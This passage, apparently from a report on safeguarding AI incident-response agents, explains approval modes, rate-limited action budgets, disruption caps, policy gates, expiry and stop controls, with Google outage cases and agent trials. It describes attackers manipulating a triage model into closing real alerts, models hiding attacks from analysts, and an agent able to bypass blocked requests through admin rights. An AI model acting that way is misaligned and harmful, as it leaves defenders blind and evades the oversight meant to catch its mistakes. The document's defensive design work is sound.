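Agent platforms already let people do more than approve or reject an action. The Singapore Consensus describes an OpenAI "watch mode," in which an agent works on sensitive sites only while the user actively supervises. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can return control to the operator, who can change the details of an action before it runs. An approver with that option could change "disable this account" to "block its logins from outside the company."

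Approving actions in batches addresses the capacity problem. One request to isolate "200 servers whose logs stopped at 3:14" takes one decision, and the approver can see a pattern that might lead them to check the monitoring server first. But one careless click takes all 200 offline. The approver could check ten at random, which takes 20 minutes. If 30% of the batch were harmless, the sample would have a 97% chance of including at least one harmless server. If only 5% were, the chance would be 40%, so a random sample isn't enough to protect the few servers that matter most, and somebody should check those individually.

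Approving a plan lets the reviewer consider the combined effect of its actions before any are taken. For the Sunday login, the plan might be to disable two named accounts and isolate one named laptop. But agents revise their plans as they learn more, and an approval that covers whatever the agent does next is little safeguard. Software would have to compare each action with the approved plan and request approval again if the action targeted a different account or machine. Hossain and colleagues recommend the same check for single actions. During a fast attack, the agent might have to request approval nearly as often as if every action required it.

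A second approver helps only if the two don't make the same mistakes. Using the rates from Bono's trial, two independent reviewers who both had to agree would let through 29% of the wrong requests instead of 54%, but they would also approve only 77% of the right ones and need twice the staff time. If both read the same misleading summary, the second might catch almost nothing. Language models that review alerts have a similar problem. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* found that a model reviewing its work in the same context could introduce new errors. A design with a separate reviewing context and stricter evidence requirements reduced missed attacks from 40.4% to 3.1%, though the study's conclusion doesn't separate their effects. Asking human approvers different questions would probably work better. A security analyst can judge whether the attack is real while somebody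 from the payments team judges what isolation would stop.

With notification and a right to cancel, an action goes ahead unless somebody objects. Suppose each of the 200 isolations runs five minutes after its notification. One person could review about seven in the first 15 minutes, and the other 193 servers would go offline without review. Under per-action approval, the same amount of checking would leave those 193 connected. Notification with a right to cancel is better for laptops but dangerous for servers that other systems depend on. A company could also use this method for only the first few isolations in an hour and require approval after that.

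## Action budgets and other limits set in advance

An *action budget* limits how many actions an agent may take in a period or how consequential they may be. A simple one lets an agent isolate a few machines in an hour and requires approval for any more. Software outside the model enforces the limit, so it holds however strongly the agent's reasoning favors continuing. The budget limits how much harm wrong actions can do before somebody notices, without having to identify which actions are wrong.

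### Four kinds of budget

A budget can limit the number of actions, how quickly the agent takes them, their combined consequences, or how much of a service is offline at once. The limits in the table are invented.

| Budget | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Count | 20 isolations a day | The agent can use all 20 in the first minute |
| Rate | 5 isolations at once, then 6 an hour | A laptop and a payment server count the same |
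| Weighted total | 40 points an hour, with a laptop costing 1, an ordinary server 10 and a payment server 50 | Somebody has to get the weights right |
| Availability cap | At most 2 of a database's 5 nodes offline | It protects only the services somebody has listed |

Isolating a payment server takes more points than the agent ever has, so under the weighted total the agent in effect needs approval to do it. The availability cap is the only one of the four budgets that doesn't refill with time. An agent that has taken two nodes offline must wait until one comes back before taking another offline, even if that takes a week.

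### What a rate limit guarantees

Network engineers often limit the rate of traffic with a *token bucket*. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* describes a bucket that fills with tokens at a steady rate up to a fixed capacity. Each packet uses one token, so a full bucket allows a short burst. For a response agent, isolating a host would use one token, and the software would block further isolations while the bucket was empty.

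Let *b* be the capacity (the largest burst), *r* the number of tokens added per hour, and *t* a period in hours. The number of isolations in that period equals the tokens in the bucket at the start, plus those added, minus those left at the end. The bucket starts with at most *b*, gains at most *rt*, and can't end below zero, so

isolations in any *t* hours ≤ *b* + *rt*.

With *b* = 5 and *r* = 6, an error that staff notice after two hours affects at most 5 + 6 × 2 = 17 hosts. The agent that mistook missing logs for an attack would have isolated 17 servers by then instead of 200. This limit holds for any two-hour period. With a simple count that resets every hour, an agent could use its full limit just before the reset and again just after it, taking twice the allowed number of actions within a minute or two.

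A company can also choose *r* based on how many hosts it is willing to lose. If it noticed mistakes in 30 minutes instead of two hours, it could raise *r* from 6 to 24 and still lose at most 17 hosts. Detecting wrongful containments sooner therefore lets the company respond faster to real attacks.

The limit also blocks correct isolations. If ransomware spreads to 400 hosts in 30 minutes, the agent can isolate only 5 + 6 × 0.5 = 8 of them, or 2%. Those isolations achieve more if they come early. If the infection starts on one host and grows exponentially, it doubles about every three and a half minutes, reaching five hosts after eight minutes and 20 after fifteen. An agent that found all five infected hosts at eight minutes could stop the outbreak with its initial burst of five isolations. At fifteen minutes, the same burst would cover only a quarter of the infected hosts.

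This favors a large burst, but a large burst also lets a mistaken agent do its damage before anyone can react. With *b* = 17 and *r* = 0, the agent can still isolate at most 17 in two hours, but it can isolate them all at once.

The company could instead raise the limit during an emergency. In *Design for Recovery*, Joyner, McCune and colleagues advise building any system that changes machines to run as fast as it might ever need to, and limiting its speed with a separate policy. In a crisis, staff can then change the policy and keep using a tool they know works. During the ransomware attack, an analyst would decide once whether the outbreak was real and then raise the limit for laptops, avoiding the queue of 400 approvals. Somebody would still have to be awake to do this, and because a series of mistaken isolations can look like an outbreak, the higher limit shouldn't apply to servers.

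### How Google erased too many disks

Operations engineers had to limit fast automation long before anyone built response agents. Google's *Emergency Response* describes a routine test in which somebody sent two consecutive requests to shut down the same small server installation. On the second request, the automation looked up which machines to retire and got an empty list. It used this list as a filter in the machine database, where an empty filter matched every machine. The automation then began erasing the disks at all of the company's small installations worldwide.

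When alerts started arriving from around the world, engineers disabled all of their team's automation. Within an hour they had moved the traffic to larger installations, which had enough spare capacity and which Google managed differently. Users probably noticed little more than slower responses, but restoring most of the lost capacity took three days. *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints* (Perot and Schulman, 2018) seems to describe the same accident, though it says that an engineer was trying to erase one rack by hand and that the cleanup took two days. In both accounts, a request meant for a few machines matched all of them.

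A budget that counted requests would not have stopped the accident, because there were only two. It would have had to work out which machines each request matched and count those instead. Response agents need the same protection whenever they can act on a group. For example, "Isolate every machine that contacted this address" might affect three laptops, or the whole company if the address belongs to a software updater.

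Perot and Schulman also describe a central service, dating from 2009, that Google's automation checks with before making a change. The automation submits what it would change and how, and the service returns a yes or no with a reason. Some of its rules are rate limits, such as decommissioning at most 1% of a datacenter's load balancers per hour. Others limit how many machines can be out of service together, or require a condition to be met first, such as that a machine has no virtual machines running before it is rebooted. The service can block changes that might affect web search if web search's on-call engineer has recently received an alert. It can also automatically refuse further changes of a kind that has just caused trouble. Perot and Schulman credit the service with preventing many outages but give no figures.

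Automatic braking would suit response agents whose mistakes show up quickly. If three business services fail just after three isolations, the agent should probably stop. But braking wouldn't have saved the five-node database in the earlier example, because it worked normally until the isolation that stopped it.

### Keeping enough of a service running

An availability cap would have saved the database. Kubernetes, an open-source system for running applications across many machines, calls its version a disruption budget, in which an application's owner states how many copies must stay available. Kubernetes' *Disruptions* gives the example of an application that needs a majority of its copies running. When an administrator empties a machine for maintenance, the software doing this sends a request to remove each copy running there. If a removal would leave too few copies, Kubernetes rejects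 the request, and the software retries until a replacement is ready or the attempt times out.

The database's owner would set the minimum at three nodes. The database team knows how many nodes it needs, and the security team doesn't have to learn that for every application in the company.

Hardware failures count against a disruption budget even though Kubernetes can't prevent them. If the budget allowed two database nodes to be down and one had already failed, a response agent could isolate only one more. But an administrator who deletes a copy of an application directly bypasses the budget. An agent with full administrator rights might also shut down a node after the software blocked its request to isolate it. Its credentials should therefore let it take nodes offline only by a route that checks the budget.

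A cap can also block necessary work. In Kubernetes' worked example, the machines run out of room for a replacement copy, and maintenance stops until somebody adds another machine. During an attack, a cap might stop the software from removing the attacker. An attacker who controls one node could even crash two others so that the cap would stop the software from isolating the first. The software should then alert the database's owner and apply a milder restriction, perhaps blocking administrator logins to the node while still allowing traffic between nodes.

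### How budgets fail

A single action can do more harm than all the others a budget allows combined. At the prices in the earlier examples, wrongly isolating 17 laptops costs $3,400, while wrongly isolating one payment server costs $300,000. A rate limit that lets the agent isolate the laptops also lets it isolate the server. The company can give the server a very high weight in the budget or require approval for any action that affects it, but then an attacker who really is on the server at night stays there until someone wakes up and responds.

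The weights may also be wrong. Disabling the mislabeled payment account, for example, would use only as many points as disabling an administrator's. It would be safer to base weights on use, such as how many other systems connected to a machine in the past month, and to give anything unfamiliar a high weight. The agent would then sometimes run out of points on unimportant test machines. Somebody would also have to keep the data up to date. Perot and Schulman recall a script that sent retired network switches to be decommissioned. When the data behind it changed, the script began to treat every load balancer in use as retired, and the load balancers kept working only by luck.

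If five agents each have a separate budget with *b* = 5 and *r* = 6, together they can isolate 85 hosts in two hours. A shared budget, enforced by whatever system carries out the isolations, would bring the limit back to 17, but false alarms from one agent could then use up the tokens another needs. If the shared budget became unavailable, every agent would have to either act without a limit or stop acting. Joyner and colleagues discuss a similar choice for a service that checks whether credentials are still valid. They warn against skipping the check during an outage, because an attacker could cause the outage deliberately, and suggest that each server keep a recent copy of the service's list. A company could similarly let each agent isolate one host while the shared budget was unavailable, which would add at most five hosts per outage.

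Finally, attackers can use up the allowance. With six tokens an hour, an attacker only has to provoke one isolation every ten minutes to keep the bucket empty, perhaps by running suspicious tools on old laptops they no longer need. The company could reserve the last two tokens for machines where endpoint protection has directly observed damage, such as a program encrypting files, but this leaves only three for a burst of less certain cases. It could also give each office its own budget, so that an attacker in one can't use up another's tokens, but three offices with the original limits could lose 51 hosts to isolation in two hours. In either design, the software should alert a person as soon as it refuses an action for lack of tokens. Attackers could then wake the on-call analyst whenever they liked, but that is better than letting them stop the agent from acting without anyone knowing.

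### Checking what the agent proposes

A budget limits the total number of actions, but it doesn't stop an agent from taking an absurd one first. A *policy gate* is ordinary deterministic code that allows, refuses or escalates each action the model proposes. In *PocketAgents*, Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) built one for containment. Each agent has an allowlist, a file that names the actions the agent may request and the details it must supply. The agent searches the logs and submits a structured report. The gate rejects the report if a required detail is missing or the requested action isn't on the list.

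Eighteen trials tested two agents and three models against a simulated attack modeled on the DarkSide ransomware group. In 13 trials, the agent blocked the attacker's connection 26 to 76 seconds after the model received its first prompt, and the attack never got past the first machine. In four, the model didn't submit a valid report, so the gate blocked nothing. In the remaining trial, the model submitted a valid report that didn't confirm an attack. In each of these five failures, the attacker infected seven machines and stole four files.

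The malformed reports show a drawback of a strict gate. In one failed trial, the model had produced eight well-formed reports during its investigation but left the report out of its final answer. Barbieri and colleagues defend the refusal because the agent might have abandoned the evidence behind an earlier report. Newer models would probably make this mistake less often. GPT-5.2, the newest of the three, contained the attack in all six trials, compared with two of six for GPT-4o mini.

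Because every trial contained a real attack, the experiment can't show how many wrongful containments a gate prevents. Checking that the target appears in the records the agent retrieved might prevent some of them. The researchers ran this check only after the trials, and every block passed. It would catch an invented address but not the containment of a real machine whose logs the agent had misread.

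One trial also shows why an allowlist should include narrow actions. The attacker's traffic and ordinary monitoring data went to the same address through different ports (numbered channels on a machine), and the agent blocked only the port the attacker was using. If its allowlist had only let it block the whole address, blocking the attacker would have cut off the monitoring too.

A gate can also require evidence that a target is safe to act on, as long as the evidence actually shows that. Google once set up a large storage system that left the first disk in each machine unused. A year later, automation treated an unused first disk as a sign that the machine held no data and wiped the whole system, though Google had other copies of the data. A response agent could make a similar mistake by treating an account as abandoned because nobody has logged in to it for a month, when it is used only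 for year-end accounting.

In the earlier payment example, the list of protected systems has to cover every account and machine that payments depend on. But a longer list gives an attacker more places where the agent can't act alone.

### Canale's gate on closing alerts

Canale measured a gate's effect more directly, but on closing alerts, not on containment. The gate let the model close an alert only if the model stated at least 90% confidence and the detection software's risk score was below 0.9. Without the gate, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite closed every alert for 17 of the 39 attacks that the software had detected. The gate reduced that number to 11 but gave analysts 4.6 more false alarms a day.

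In the day and a half that Canale scored, this meant about seven extra false alarms for six recovered attacks, which almost any security team would accept. But attacks were unrealistically common in the simulation. If they were a hundred times rarer and harmless activity stayed the same, each recovered attack would come with about 115 extra false alarms, and the decision would be much harder.

The gate also made manipulation harder without preventing it. When an attacker could revise a cover story up to eight times, flash-lite closed 56% of the attacks it hadn't already closed unprompted. The gate reduced this to 30%.

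Canale then built a complete pipeline with better detection, in which the riskiest alerts went straight to analysts and Gemini 4 judged only the rest. In three simulations, the pipeline showed analysts 61% of all attacks, with 5.8 false alarms a day. The model decided whether analysts would see 25 of the detected attacks, and it hid none of them. In three new simulations, generated after Canale had finalized the design, the pipeline showed analysts 57% of the attacks, and the model hid four.

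In the original three simulations, the pipeline caught 113 of the 128 attacks (88%) whose types its detection rules had been tuned on, but only 14 of the 81 other attacks (17%). The gate could not affect most of the missed attacks because the model never received an alert about them.

A gate for containment shouldn't rely on the model's stated confidence either. When Canale replaced Gemini with small models trained for the task, the small models gave 90% confidence with every answer, so they always met the confidence condition. One of them hid 15 of the 25 attacks. The risk score was more useful because the model couldn't change it.

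### Limiting how long a mistake lasts

Some mistaken actions will pass every check, so the company also needs to limit how long they do harm. One way is to act in stages. An agent that wants to isolate 21 servers could isolate one, wait five minutes to see whether other systems fail, isolate four more, wait again, and then isolate the last 16. If the harm appears within the first five minutes, the agent can stop after isolating only one server. But if the attack is real, staging leaves 20 servers exposed for at least five minutes and 16 of them for at least ten.

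Automatic expiry limits how many hosts can be offline at once. If every isolation ends after *E* hours, only hosts the agent isolated within the last *E* hours are still offline, so there can never be more than *b* + *rE*. With the same *b* and *r* and a four-hour expiry, the limit is 29 hosts. Without expiry, a mistaken agent could have 149 hosts offline after a day without exceeding its rate limit. Renewing an isolation must also use a token, or the agent could keep every host offline indefinitely.

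When an isolation expires, it can reconnect an attacker, so the software should warn staff beforehand and let them extend the isolation if it is justified. It should also time the isolation by hours elapsed instead of storing a release date and time. Joyner and colleagues recommend this because a wrong system clock could release every machine early or keep them offline for years.

Undoing an action by hand is reliable only if somebody has tested the procedure. Google once blocked access to one database out of a hundred to look for hidden dependencies, and users lost access to important systems within minutes. Engineers tried to roll back the change but couldn't, because they had never tested the rollback procedure. They restored access within an hour by another method, which they had tested. Google now requires rollback tests before large experiments of this kind.

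Testing recovery on one machine isn't enough. After the disk-erasure accident, recovery was slow partly because Google's installation system couldn't set up thousands of machines at once. A budget makes recovery easier to prepare for because it limits how many actions staff might have to undo. If at most 29 hosts can be offline, the company can practice releasing 29 together.

If the agent goes wrong, staff need a way to stop it. OpenAI points out that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate operations. Ending a task may not cancel an access token the agent has already passed to another service, and revoking a credential doesn't stop work already underway. A stop control should therefore end the agent's tasks, revoke its access, cancel any waiting actions, and check that nothing is still running. If every action has to pass through the shared budget, the control can also set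 that budget to zero, which blocks new actions at once even if an old token still works. It shouldn't release the machines the agent has isolated, because some of them may be under attack.

An attacker could misuse a control that revokes credentials. Joyner and colleagues consider an attacker who tries to revoke the credentials of every server in a company. As a safeguard, each server can reject any revocation list that includes its own credentials. A list that names every server then has no effect, and a single list can disable at most about half the servers. For a response agent, a simpler safeguard is to let the stop control revoke only the agent's own credentials. Governments have also begun to advise on such preparations. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, reports that three US agencies published ten voluntary practices in October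 2026.

### One incident under a combined design

Suppose the Sunday login at 3:10 a.m. is the start of a ransomware attack. The company gives all its agents one shared bucket with *b* = 5 and *r* = 6, and reserves the last two tokens for machines where endpoint protection detects a program encrypting files. Disabling an account also uses a token. Isolations expire after four hours, and acting on anything that payments depend on requires approval from the payments team.

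| Time | What the agent requests | What the gate does | Whole tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:12 | Disable the finance account and a second account that receives its mail | Allows both | 3 |
| 3:14 | Isolate eight laptops that are encrypting files | Allows three, refuses five and alerts the on-call analyst | 0 |
| 3:16 | Disable an "administrator" account that the attacker also tried | Refuses and alerts the payments team | 0 |
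| 3:22 to 3:42 | Isolate more laptops | Allows one every ten minutes | 0 |

The account that processes payments is still mislabeled "administrator", but the gate checks the login records and finds that a program on the payment servers has used the account every few minutes for the past month. While the payments team wakes up, the gate limits the account to logins from those servers, so payments continue. The company tested and approved this restriction in advance.

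The analyst logs in at 3:44, half an hour after the alert. By then the ransomware has reached 40 laptops, and the agent has isolated six. The analyst confirms the attack from the endpoint records, not from the agent's summary, and raises the laptop limit for one hour. The agent isolates the other 34 within about a minute.

Without a budget, the agent would have isolated all eight infected laptops at 3:14, which might have ended the attack. The company may have lost 32 laptops because of the limit.

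Suppose instead that the laptops were never under attack, and the IT department was installing disk-encryption software on 400 of them over the weekend. An agent without a budget could isolate all 400. With the budget, the analyst finds six laptops offline at 3:44, uses the stop control and releases them. If nobody had looked until 5:12, two hours after the agent's first action, the agent would have isolated at most 15 laptops and disabled the two accounts.

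If a wrongly isolated laptop costs $200 and one left to an attacker costs $20,000, as assumed earlier, the budget saves about $79,000 in the false outbreak and loses $640,000 in the real one. It saves money overall only if false outbreaks are at least eight times as common as real ones. They may well be, but with these figures the company should probably allow a much larger burst for laptops and keep the tight limit for servers.
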